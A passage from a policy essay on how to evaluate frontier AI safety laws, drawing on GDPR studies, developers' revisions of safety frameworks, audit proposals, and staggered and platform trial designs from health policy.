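| Data for the GDPR | Data for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Thousands of websites and millions of apps | A handful of developers and a few dozen large models |
| The same website to measure again a year later | Versions that customers soon abandon and developers retire |
| Duties and the power to fine began on one day | In the EU, the power to fine began a year after the duties |
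| Different treatment of visitors from different regions | Usually one model for every region |
| Daily or weekly readings | Possible for models in service, but few long public records |

The number of websites made a big difference to precision. Johnson and colleagues estimated the fall of 2.1 vendors with a standard error of 0.063, so chance was a very unlikely explanation. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of sites. With ten randomly chosen sites, it would have been about 52 times as large:

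```
√(27,303 / 10) = 52
0.063 × 52     = 3.3 vendors
```

With only ten companies, the uncertainty would have been larger than the effect, and most frontier AI laws cover fewer than ten.

A website can change and still be the same subject of study, unlike a model version. A newspaper can redesign its site every month and replace all its advertising vendors, and researchers can still find it at the same address. Johnson and colleagues were able to scan about 97% of the sites both before the law and 27 weeks afterwards.

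The lack of frequent measurements is the easiest gap to fill, because researchers could send the same requests to every available model each day. This would show which day a developer changed a filter and might help distinguish that change from a new release, much as daily app counts helped separate the effect of Google's app removals from that of the GDPR. But it wouldn't increase the number of developers or provide a model that the law hadn't affected.

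Some important information about AI is also harder to see from outside. Researchers can use a browser to see which vendors a website contacts, but they can't tell from a chatbot's answers how long its developer tested it or who had access to its weights. The vendor study worked partly because the French and Irish regulators could use almost the same method in their own audits. For AI, regulators can demand access that researchers don't have, so outsiders may be unable to check a regulator's results.

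### Costs are easier to measure than privacy

The GDPR's main purpose was to protect people's personal data. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, found that existing studies mainly measured economic and competitive effects and seldom assessed the law against its stated aims. This is partly because companies already keep records of sales, investment and customers, while nobody keeps a comparable record of privacy.

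The researchers who did study privacy had to measure it indirectly. Janßen and colleagues recorded whether apps asked for sensitive permissions. Apps launched after the GDPR were 6.5 percentage points less likely to ask, but only 2.3 points less likely once the researchers accounted for the existing trend. About two thirds of the apparent improvement may therefore have happened without the law.

The number of vendors is an ambiguous measure too. When a website contacts fewer companies, fewer of them receive a visitor's data. But sites tended to keep the largest vendors, as the standard index of market concentration shows:

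```
concentration = sum of (each vendor's percentage share)²

just before the GDPR:  146
one week later:        171, a rise of 17%
```

Google's share of the connections, with its services counted together, rose from 28.8% to 31.9%. Whether this is an improvement may depend on which is the greater concern, small, careless data brokers or one company knowing too much, so the number of vendors isn't enough to judge it.

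Surveys come closer to people's experience. Johnson describes yearly surveys of Norwegian students from 2018 to 2020 that found no increase in their awareness of privacy or their sense of control over their data. Counts of data breaches have the same weakness as counts of AI incidents, because the GDPR requires firms to report breaches and so can itself raise the count.

Costs can dominate an evaluation even if the benefits are larger. Janßen and colleagues estimated that fewer new apps would eventually reduce the value that consumers get from apps by 32%. They didn't estimate the value of better privacy, and said that policymakers would have to weigh it against the cost. The 32% estimate also depends on the GDPR having caused the fall in new apps.

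The same imbalance is likely with AI safety laws. An evaluator can find out how much developers spent on audits, how many weeks a release was late and whether fewer companies entered the market. A cyberattack that didn't happen leaves no invoice. Say a law costs developers $500 million a year and is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost $50 billion:

```
break-even = $0.5 billion / $50 billion
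           = 1 percentage point off the yearly risk
```

An evaluator could measure the $500 million cost fairly accurately, but a few years of data wouldn't be enough to detect a one-point change in the risk. If the report gave only the cost, readers might assume that the benefit was zero. With a break-even figure, they could at least see how much the law would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost, and compare that with evidence on whether developers found and fixed dangerous flaws.

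## Evaluating developers' practices instead of model versions

For AI laws, the closest equivalent to the long-lived websites in the GDPR studies is a developer. An evaluator can record how long outsiders tested each new OpenAI model, for example, and compare the figures from before and after a law even if the earlier models are no longer available. The argument for evaluating practices like this one runs roughly as follows:

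1. Developers last much longer than the model versions they release.
2. Frontier AI laws impose many of their duties on developers.
3. An evaluator can observe the same practice across several generations of models.
4. So a developer's practices are a better unit for a before-and-after evaluation than model versions.

Even if the premises are all true, the conclusion follows only if better practices reduce harm. Legislators want to prevent harm, and a company could improve its practices without making anyone safer.

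### How long commitments last

Companies outlast their models. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023 and was still revising it in July 2026, after retiring every model it sold in 2023. A developer's lead in capability also fades much more slowly than a single model version's market share, but its safety practices may not last as long.

The best evidence on this comes from *Silent Revision*, in which Louis Yiven Zhu of the University of Oxford collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Only seven developers had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven, and recorded whether each was kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, added or moved to another document. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it,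 who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose or what would follow from a test result.

Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, developers had weakened, removed or moved 230, or 75%. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If they count as changes too, the share is much lower:

```
existing commitments only:  230 / 306         = 75%
with additions:             230 / (306 + 173) = 48%
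```

The 75% is therefore good evidence that developers tend to loosen existing commitments, but not that the frameworks became weaker overall. A new commitment may matter more or less than the one it replaces, and a count doesn't measure that. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one way and looser in another. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%.

Developers' safety frameworks can change as often as their models do. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and four more versions by July, about four to six weeks apart, a faster pace than its Opus releases. Version 3.0 left only nine of 69 earlier commitments materially unchanged, but the next revision changed only five of 61. Because a new version can contain so few changes, an evaluator should track individual commitments rather than version numbers.

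Keeping copies of the old versions takes some care. Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework in March 2025 without changing the version number, and the new text no longer covered models that only match the most capable ones. Anthropic lists the changes to its separate compliance framework, but Zhu could no longer find the three earlier versions on the company's portal, so outsiders can't check the list against them.

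### Changes that developers don't announce

An evaluator might hope to save work by reading developers' own summaries of their revisions. *Silent Revision* tested how much a reader would learn from them. Zhu called a change "announced" if the summary made clear that the commitment had changed and in which direction, "partially announced" if it identified only the commitment or the type of commitment, and "silent" if it did neither. The strict rate treats partial announcements as silent, and the lenient rate doesn't:

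```
strict rate  = (118 silent + 134 partially announced) / 392 = 64%
lenient rate =  118 silent / 392                            = 30%
```

The 392 changes come from the eight pairs of versions for which the developer published some account of the revision. xAI published no account for its four pairs. If its 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would be 71%.

Google DeepMind announced one change only in part. It said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capability levels, but it had deleted the example of AI progress doubling in speed from one of them. OpenAI replaced a commitment to enable outside research and government access with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and did not mention this in its twelve-item list of changes.

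By the strict standard, 70% of weakened commitments went unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. By the lenient standard, the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often but describe weakened commitments more vaguely.

Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, so Claude was judging its own developer's documents as well as those of other developers. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty commitments. On whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent, their agreement with Zhu's codes was 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion. When Zhu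 re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate drops to 49% if each section of a framework counts once.

Zhu also makes a small before-and-after comparison for SB 53, which requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it. However, only two companies appear in both periods. Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The other revisions came from OpenAI before the law and from Meta, Microsoft and Naver after it. Zhu draws no causal conclusion, and eight revisions are too few to support one.

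### Regulating companies instead of models

The American state laws largely fit the premise that legal duties fall on developers, since only a developer can write a safety framework, report an incident or protect a whistleblower. But some duties apply to each model separately. Illinois, for instance, requires a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, according to Levi and colleagues, and the EU requires providers to evaluate each model with systemic risk. An evaluator can still treat these duties as developer practices by recording what the developer did for each model.

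Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should go further and decide which developers to cover based on characteristics of the company rather than its models. They suggest, for example, a threshold of $1 billion a year in spending on advanced AI research and development. They compare AI developers to banks, which American law regulates partly as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time, by contrast, because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

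Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to risks that don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method from foreign spies, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model that crosses a compute threshold. And a law that applies to each "new model" has to define that term, which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine existing models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have companies disclose at regular intervals any new capabilities they had found in their models. This would also help evaluators, who would get data on fixed dates whether or not a company had released anything.

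One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to many smaller developers. They think company-based rules would still be necessary in that case but might not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the rest of the problem.

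An evaluator doesn't have to study the same thing a law regulates. SB 53 covers companies based on a model's training compute, but an evaluator can still follow those companies over time. Company-based rules wouldn't produce a larger sample either, since there are only five to ten frontier developers in the United States by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count.

### Four million pages on Hugging Face

Small developers provide a much larger sample. Huge numbers of them publish on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, datasets and applications, where each item can have a "card" that describes it. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched about 4.2 million cards for references to the EU's AI Act. They collected items created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

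Only 1,394 cards, about one in 3,000, contained a relevant mention in English. Of these, 1,129 made statements about compliance or responsibility, often in a sentence or two. Some owners said they complied and others left compliance to their users, but few explained how they or their users would comply. One owner argued that the Act didn't cover a model because of its low training compute, relying on a figure that appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

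The study can't show how many developers comply, because an owner can follow the rules without naming the Act, and many of the items may carry few or no duties under it. The count also covers only one moment. But Hugging Face keeps a dated history of changes to each item, so a researcher could reconstruct what many owners had written before August 2025 and compare it with what they wrote later. That would provide the baseline that studies of frontier developers usually lack, although it would show only what owners wrote.

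Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also found evidence that the Act can affect model turnover. The developer of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, said it had retired versions 2.0 and 2.1 partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements". An evaluator who recorded the developer's decisions would see this effect.

### When documents don't match conduct

Much of the evidence on frontier developers' practices also comes from what they write. The median framework scored only 18% in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, but a company that copied the best existing commitment on each of the 65 criteria would score 54%, so the low scores aren't simply due to impossible criteria. The scores rate promises, so a company that doesn't keep its promises can score too high. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which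 developers usually publish them. A company with careful staff and a vague framework would score too low.

The ranking also depends on what the evaluator scores. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. On AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers practices outside the frameworks, Meta scored 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

Independent audits could show whether companies do what they write. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can still be misleading. A company's best-known product may be safe while an internal model with fewer restrictions isn't, or its public service may be secure while thieves can reach the stored weights. (Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's many authors, so it isn't fully independent support for their view.)

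Deeper audits can reveal more. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of depth. At the first, which they estimate would cost $300,000–600,000, auditors largely accept what the company tells them and can't detect gaps between documents and practice. At the second, auditors would spend months gathering direct evidence, at a cost of around $1 million or more. They could find such gaps in the areas they examined, but would still miss sophisticated fraud and problems elsewhere. The third and fourth levels would detect most or all deliberate concealment, but the third is very difficult today and the fourth isn't yet feasible.

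An audit that takes several months may end after the model it began with has been replaced. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest matching how often each part of a company is checked to how quickly it changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review major decisions at each release or serious incident, and use software to monitor the running service continuously. The auditors' conclusions would lapse if the conditions they were based on changed.

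The yearly audits in Illinois will be a partial test of these ideas. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor will see unredacted documents (Wilson Sonsini), and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it (Levi and colleagues). A bill introduced in the New York State Senate would also provide for outside verification. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the first required one. If a few developers published their trial results, evaluators would have at least a partial baseline.

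### When companies aim at the score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index showed that companies respond to scoring, but they may change whatever an evaluator counts without improving anything else. For example, if an evaluator counts days of external testing, a developer could triple its score by giving outside testers thirty days with a heavily restricted model instead of ten days with full access.

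Lowering the standard is another way to improve a score. The Illinois audits will check whether companies follow "their own standards", as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it. Suppose a developer makes ten commitments and keeps eight:

```
before:                                    8 / 10 = 80%
after dropping the two it doesn't keep:    8 / 8  = 100%
```

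The developer's compliance rises by 20 percentage points although its conduct hasn't changed. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by reporting compliance with a fixed list of practices as well as with the current framework. The fixed list matters because frameworks can change, as xAI's did. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities in July 2025, and the final framework published that August no longer had them.

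Auditors can make their evaluations harder to game by choosing their own tests and keeping the details secret until they run them. But outsiders can't check a measure while it is secret. A reasonable compromise is to publish the list of practices in advance but choose at random which releases to examine closely.

### The missing link to harm

Nobody has yet shown that better scores on these practices lead to fewer disasters. Stelling and colleagues say that closing the gap between the median framework and the best existing commitments could make AI substantially safer, but only "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". They scored whether a framework describes a process, so a company could earn full marks for a danger threshold that was far too high.

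Comparing incident rates might even give the wrong answer, because developers have good reason to test their most dangerous models the longest. Suppose outside testing halves the chance of a serious incident, but developers use it only for high-risk models:

| Type of model | Chance of an incident without testing | Outside testing | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 10% | Yes | 5% |
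| Low-risk | 2% | No | 2% |

Incidents are two and a half times as common among the tested models, so testing appears harmful even though it prevented half the incidents it could have affected.

Evidence about the steps in between is easier to get. If outside testers find a way to extract instructions for a weapon, the developer fixes it before release, and the same testers can't reproduce it afterwards, the testing has removed a weakness. We still don't know how many attacks this prevented, since attackers might never have found the weakness or might find another one. But a confirmed fix is much better evidence than a longer framework or more days of testing.

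### A panel of practices for every release

Evaluators could start by recording a few practices each time a developer releases a model. Statisticians call repeated measurements of the same subjects a panel, and here the subjects would be the developers:

| Practice | What to record for each release |
|---|---|
| External testing | Days of access for each outside tester, and whether they could test a version without safeguards |
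| Independence | Who paid the testers, and whether they could publish without the developer's approval |
| Response to results | Serious problems found, how many the developer fixed before release, and any delay |
| Match with the product | Whether testers had the same model, instructions and filters as customers |
| Internal use | Days that staff used the model before the company finished its risk assessment |
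| Safety framework | Commitments that the developer strengthened, weakened, added or removed since its last release |

The response to results is probably the most informative row, because it is the closest to harm and the hardest to improve with paperwork. But a developer that reports no serious problems may have a safe model or poor testers, so an evaluator should read this row together with the two above it. Adding all six rows into one score would hide that difference and let a developer make up for weaker testing by publishing more about its framework.

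Some of the information should soon be available. According to Morrison Foerster, large developers in Illinois must summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in a machine-readable report on each new frontier model. That summary could be anything from a sentence to a full timetable, so a regulator would need to ask for the number of days and types of access. No developer in Stelling and colleagues' study promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, which suggests information on evaluators' independence will be harder to get.

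The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a release, which brings back the problem of defining a new model. A simple rule would be to include every version that a developer sells under its own name, and to assess developers every six months if they release nothing. Without the six-month assessments, a developer that used a powerful model only internally would drop out of the panel.

A panel also looks larger than it is. Six developers with ten releases each produce sixty rows, but a company's releases tend to resemble each other because the same people follow the same procedures. If r is the correlation between releases from the same developer, a standard formula gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative about the average:

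```
effective number = total releases / (1 + (releases per developer − 1) × r)

with r = 0.8:  60 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = about 7
```

When each developer's releases are this similar, even a hundred from each of the six companies would give an effective sample size of only about 7.5. More releases would show when each company changed its practices, but they would add little information about the law's average effect.

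## Repeated and staggered evaluation designs from health policy

Panel data on developers' practices can show when each company changed its behaviour, but frequent measurement alone can't show that a law caused the change. Health researchers have faced this problem for decades, because surgical devices, payment rules and health apps also change during a study. These researchers measure repeatedly and, where they can, control who receives a treatment and when.

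### Rapid-cycle evaluation

The CMS Innovation Center tests new ways of paying for and delivering care under Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes in the United States. (CMS is the federal agency that runs them.) Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS’ Innovation Center Uses Rapid-Cycle Approach to Test New Healthcare Models* describes its method as continuous data collection with rapid feedback. In outline:

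1. The centre chooses a change to test and the providers or states that will try it.
2. It collects data throughout the test, largely from the claims that providers submit for payment.
3. Evaluators compare the participants with similar providers or states outside the test.
4. The centre shares results with participants during the test, so that they can improve (as CMS describes in an archived account).
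5. The government uses the results to decide whether to expand, change or end the test.

One of these tests covered repeated, scheduled, non-emergency ambulance trips, such as trips to dialysis. Audits had found that Medicare was paying for many trips that broke its rules. From December 2014, ambulance companies in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina had to get approval in advance or have their claims reviewed before payment. Five more states and the District of Columbia joined in January 2016.

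Asher, Contreary and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Medicare Prior Authorization Model for RSNAT*, used quarterly data from 2012 to 2019 to compare these places with matched states. They studied patients with kidney failure or severe pressure ulcers, who accounted for more than 85% of the claims. Use of the service fell by 72%, which saved about $746 million. Emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths didn't rise relative to the comparison states, though many of the staff and patients the researchers consulted thought the rule could harm some vulnerable people.

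| | First group (2014) | Second group (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in spending per patient per quarter | $481 | $112 |
| The same, as a percentage | 74% | 64% |
| Ambulance companies that left within a year | 45% | 13% |

CMS had started with states where spending was unusually high, so Asher and colleagues consider the second group a better guide to the savings from a national programme. An evaluator who had only the first group's results might have expected more than four times the saving per patient. An AI law that started with the least careful developers could produce a similarly misleading first result.

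Some of the fall in Pennsylvania and New Jersey may be due to a separate ban on new ambulance companies joining Medicare, and comparing them with other states can't rule this out. CMS imposed the ban in the Philadelphia area, including nearby parts of New Jersey, in 2013 and extended it to all of both states from 2016 to 2019.

Rapid feedback didn't lead to a rapid decision either. Medicare's chief actuary certified in March 2018 that national expansion would save money, according to CMS's *Prior Authorization of Repetitive, Scheduled Non-Emergent Ambulance Transport*. The agency announced the expansion in September 2020, almost six years after the test began, which is more than four times the median service life of an AI model version.

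### Stepped-wedge rollouts

CMS and Congress chose the order in which the ambulance rule reached different states, whereas researchers running a stepped-wedge trial randomize the order. All the groups, such as hospitals or towns, start without the treatment. At regular intervals, one or more groups switch to it, until every group has it. Groups still waiting serve as a comparison for those that have switched.

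Random order matters because officials might otherwise begin with the places that are worst off or most willing. *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* (Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues, 2015) discusses a hospital study whose investigators decided against randomising for ethical and logistical reasons. The paper argues that randomisation rules out systematically biased allocation, but that researchers with few groups may also need to match similar groups beforehand and adjust the results afterwards.

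In a staggered design, the untreated measurements come, on average, from earlier dates than the treated ones, as *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* explains. If the outcome is improving anyway, a simple comparison of the two will make a useless treatment look good. Researchers therefore usually estimate a separate effect for each period, as the study of American election laws did for each year, but not always. *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* reviewed ten completed analyses and found that only six reported the trend over time and one made no adjustment for it. With AI models, the trend could easily be larger than the law's effect.

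### Platform trials and concurrent controls

A platform trial tests several treatments against one shared control group, and researchers can add or drop treatments as it goes on. Britain's RECOVERY trial used this design for Covid-19. Between 19 March and 8 June 2020, it randomly assigned 11,303 hospital patients to various treatments or to usual care alone. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) report its results for dexamethasone, a cheap steroid:

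| Patients' condition at the start | Deaths within 28 days, dexamethasone | Deaths within 28 days, usual care |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| On oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| Neither | 17.8% | 14.0% |

Dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients who needed help with breathing. Among those who didn't, the death rate was higher with the drug than with usual care, but the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers couldn't estimate at the start how many patients they would need, so a committee that hadn't seen the results settled on at least 2,000 for dexamethasone and 4,000 for usual care while the trial was running. A preliminary report appeared in July, four months after the first patient joined.

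The patients in this comparison were concurrent controls, meaning that doctors could have assigned them to either group at the time they joined. A treatment added later also has non-concurrent controls, who joined before it was available. Including them makes the sample larger, but *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* warns that they can bias the estimate and produce more false positives if outcomes change over time. In a hypothetical case, better nursing cuts deaths under usual care from 30% to 24%, and then a useless new drug joins the trial:

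```
new drug:                               24%
concurrent controls:                    24%   → no effect
early and late controls, equal numbers: 27%   → apparent fall of 3 points
```

According to *Developing generic templates to shape the future*, such trends can come from changes in patients, in the disease, in standard care and in how researchers assess outcomes. AI has close equivalents in its users, models, safeguards and tests. This is another reason to retest older models alongside new ones instead of relying on their old scores.

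### Trials that follow a changing technology

Dexamethasone was the same drug in March and June, but surgical devices may change in that time. In the 1990s, surgeons began to repair swollen aortas by inserting a fabric tube through a blood vessel, and the designs changed almost monthly. *Trials and fast changing technologies* (Lilford, Braunholtz and colleagues, 2000) quotes the economist Martin Buxton: "It's always too early to start a trial, until it is too late." If researchers waited for a stable design, surgeons might have made up their minds without good evidence by the time a trial began.

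Tracker trials are a proposed design that begins early and changes along with the technology. Each surgeon randomly assigns patients to standard treatment or to whichever new device the surgeon is prepared to use. Researchers can add new devices and drop poor ones, and the trial has no fixed size or end date. In the proposal's worked example, researchers analyse the data and revise the plan every quarter.

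Since few patients receive any one version of a device, researchers also pool evidence across devices with what Lilford and colleagues call "family resemblances". If several devices contain the same metal, each device's results provide evidence about that metal. In the example, researchers discover that one material performs badly after a few years and warn patients who have any device made with it. An AI evaluator could similarly group models that use the same kind of input filter, and learn about the filter even after those models are no longer in use.

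The example is invented, so it shows how a tracker trial might run but not that one has succeeded. Most comparisons between new devices would be non-randomised, because each surgeon knows only a few of them. Flexible plans also make it easier for researchers to change the analysis until they get the answer they want. *Adapting clinical trials in health research* describes a stricter approach, in which researchers specify before the study begins which changes are permitted and which results would trigger them.

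RECOVERY shows why even sensible unplanned changes to an analysis need care. Patients who received dexamethasone happened to be 1.1 years older on average, and Horby and colleagues adjusted for age after noticing the imbalance. The adjusted death rate was 17% lower with the drug, whereas the raw percentages differ by about 11%. They disclosed the change and also published the unadjusted results, so readers can see how much it mattered.

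### Testing a principle instead of a product

Researchers who test a health app must either freeze it until it is out of date or improve it during the trial and not know exactly what they tested. Mohr, Schueller and colleagues (2015), in *Trials of Intervention Principles*, suggest testing the idea behind the app instead. Before the trial, researchers write a statement of what the app does to help people and what result it should produce. They can then make any change to the app that keeps the statement true.

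Mohr and colleagues give the example of MyFitnessPal, an app that helps people lose weight by setting goals, recording what they eat and getting feedback. A barcode scanner only makes recording easier, so researchers could add it during a trial. Social networking might motivate people in other ways, such as advice or accountability to friends. If researchers added it during the trial and users then lost more weight, they couldn't tell whether goals and feedback had caused it. Mohr and colleagues also warn that a series of small changes can add up to a different treatment, so researchers should compare each version with the original as well as with the previous one.

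For an AI law, the principle might be that outside testers try to misuse every new model before release and the developer fixes the serious problems they find. The models and tests could change without departing from that principle, but testers could not be given the power to block a release, because developers might then change their behavior in response to that power rather than to the testing.

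The result would be an average over all the model generations, which can hide differences between them. If testing prevents ten serious problems in the first generation and none in the next, the average is five, even though the effect has disappeared. An evaluator should report each generation's result alongside the average and check whether the effect is fading.

### A staggered reporting duty

These methods could be combined for AI. Suppose a regulator requires nine developers to report every serious weakness that testers find in a model and to explain how the developer responded. The regulator randomly assigns the developers to three groups of three, and the requirement takes effect for one group each quarter, starting in the second quarter.

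The number of reports wouldn't be a suitable outcome, since developers without the duty would file none. Instead, an independent evaluator sends the same harmful requests to all nine developers' leading models every quarter. The figures below show the average share that the models answer, with an asterisk where the duty applies:

| Group | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
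| A | 20% | 15%* | 12%* | 11%* |
| B | 24% | 22% | 16%* | 15%* |
| C | 22% | 20% | 17% | 13%* |

A simple before-and-after comparison gives a fall of nine points, from an average of 22% to 13%. The groups still waiting show that much of this would have happened anyway:

```
quarter 2:  A fell by 5 points, B and C by 2   →  effect of −3
quarter 3:  B fell by 6 points, C by 3         →  effect of −3
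```

By the fourth quarter, no group was still waiting. Group C fell by four points and the others by one. This again suggests an effect of −3, but only if the duty's effect on A and B had stopped growing. If that effect had grown by another two points that quarter, A and B would have fallen by three, and the estimate for C would have shrunk to −1. The second and third quarters therefore provide better evidence.

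The evaluator would also retest every older model still in service, which helps when developers release models at different times. If all three developers in group A launched new models in the second quarter and nobody else did, the three-point difference might be due to the launches. Comparing only older models would avoid this problem, but it would miss any effect on training.

The evaluator would publish the rules for changing the study before it began:

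- If most leading models answer fewer than 2% of the requests, add harder ones and run both sets on every available model for two quarters (to link the old scores to the new).
- If a model leaves service, keep its past results but don't assume that its last score would have continued.
- If a group under the duty does at least five points worse than the waiting groups for two quarters in a row, pause the rollout.
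- Carry out one main test of the duty's effect, using data up to the third quarter.

This study would estimate how much the duty changed developers' current models in its first two quarters, using developers not yet subject to it as the comparison. The estimate wouldn't depend on any one version staying available. It would leave out long-term effects, effects on actual harm, and effects shared equally by all nine developers.

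### Obstacles to staggering an AI law

CMS could stagger its ambulance rule because Medicare was paying for the trips. AI regulators don't have that leverage over most developers, and the laws they enforce generally set one start date for similar companies. A legislature could write a staggered start into a law, but the companies chosen to go first would probably object that their rivals had an advantage. A voluntary trial would be easier to arrange but would attract the most careful developers. Hammond (2025), in *How to Reform the CMS Innovation Center*, blames the poor results of the centre's tests on voluntary participation, flawed benchmarks and too little focus on savings.

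A regulator might have more freedom to stagger inspections. If it can examine only three developers in depth each quarter, it could choose them at random. Comparing inspected developers with those not yet inspected would answer a narrower but still useful question: what an inspection adds to a duty that already applies to everyone.

Staggering makes better use of a few developers than a single split does, because nine developers can be divided into three ordered groups of three in 1,680 ways. But one unusual release can still change a group's average a lot, and there may not be nine suitable developers.

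Developers also watch each other, and a group that knows its turn is next may prepare early. Suppose group B does this in the second quarter and falls by four points instead of two. The two waiting groups then fall by three points on average, and the estimated effect shrinks from −3 to −2. Ideally, groups wouldn't know when they were due to start, but *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* notes that in practice they may want to know so they can prepare. CMS announced the ambulance test on 14 November 2014 and began it the next month, which left the first states little time to react. A developer that has to set up a reporting system would reasonably ask for more notice.

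Every extra analysis is another chance to find an effect that isn't there. If an evaluator uses the usual 5% threshold and each quarter's data are independent, then with a law that does nothing:

```
chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95^n

 1 analysis:   5%
 4 analyses:  19%
12 analyses:  46%
```

If an evaluator tests three outcomes in each of the 12 quarters and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 84%. The chance is lower if each analysis reuses the earlier data, because the results overlap, but it is still about 19% after ten such analyses. The evaluator can divide the significance threshold by the number of analyses, which lowers it from 5% to 0.42% for each of the 12. This keeps the overall chance below 5%, but an effect must then be about 46% larger to count as significant.

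A less strict standard is enough for some decisions. Mohr and colleagues would accept a false-positive rate of 50% when researchers are only choosing between two versions of an app within a trial, as long as they don't generalise from the result. A regulator could likewise redesign a reporting form on weak evidence, but should require much stronger evidence before announcing that a law works.

Evaluators who want quick feedback also tend to choose outcomes that change quickly. The Innovation Center now runs randomised trials that finish within months. In the first, described in CMS's *Rapid Cycle Innovation Program*, the main outcome was whether a patient scheduled a visit within seven days of being contacted. A secondary outcome was whether the patient received the intended care within 180 days, and better health was not a listed outcome. An AI regulator could easily choose to count reports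 filed on time because that number changes every quarter, while a developer's security may take years to improve.

Early results can also look worse than later ones. Medicare rejected a larger share of claims when the ambulance rule began, but the rejection rate returned to its old level within two years. An evaluator who stopped after a few quarters would have mistaken a temporary increase for a lasting one. *Evidence-based medicine in rapidly changing technologies* (2008) recommends supplementing tracker trials with large clinical databases, particularly for long-term results. The AI equivalent would be a permanent record of incidents and test results that continued after the rollout ended.

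### What SB 53 and the AI Act allow

California's SB 53 already supports repeated measurement. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act early may lock in ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. The law requires companies to disclose the evidence behind their safety practices and lets the government check it, which should help legislators write better rules.

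Many details are still undecided, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. These choices will also affect evaluators. Researchers can build a series of results across model generations if California asks every developer for the same facts in the same format. Letting each company choose its own format may leave them with many reports that are hard to compare.

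The quality of the evidence also depends on who checks it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the state Attorney General's suspicions. This is compatible with the Carnegie account, since officials can have the power to check a claim without a routine for doing so. *Trust but Verify* itself calls for California to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system.

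SB 53 took effect for all covered developers on the same day, so it created no waiting group. The New York and Illinois laws won't create one either, because they will apply to the same few developers that California's law already covers. The ambulance rule, by contrast, reached different companies at different times.

The EU's AI Act makes learning an explicit aim of its regulatory sandboxes, supervised programmes in which companies test AI systems with help from regulators. In *MARLA*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) propose a cycle for using that experience to improve the rules. Companies and regulators turn a legal requirement into something they can test, assess the system, report the results, learn from them and adapt. The last step could range from adding a filter to amending the Act.

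In one pilot, the researchers worked with a Luxembourg bank to test its chatbot for bias. Bank staff helped expand the list of customer characteristics from seven to eleven and wrote more than a hundred test cases in three languages. The tests found no overt discrimination, but the chatbot's safety filters blocked some requests about one group while allowing similar requests about another. The bank decided to adjust the chatbot. The pilot provides useful evidence about how to test for bias, and other companies could reuse the method even after the bank replaces its model.

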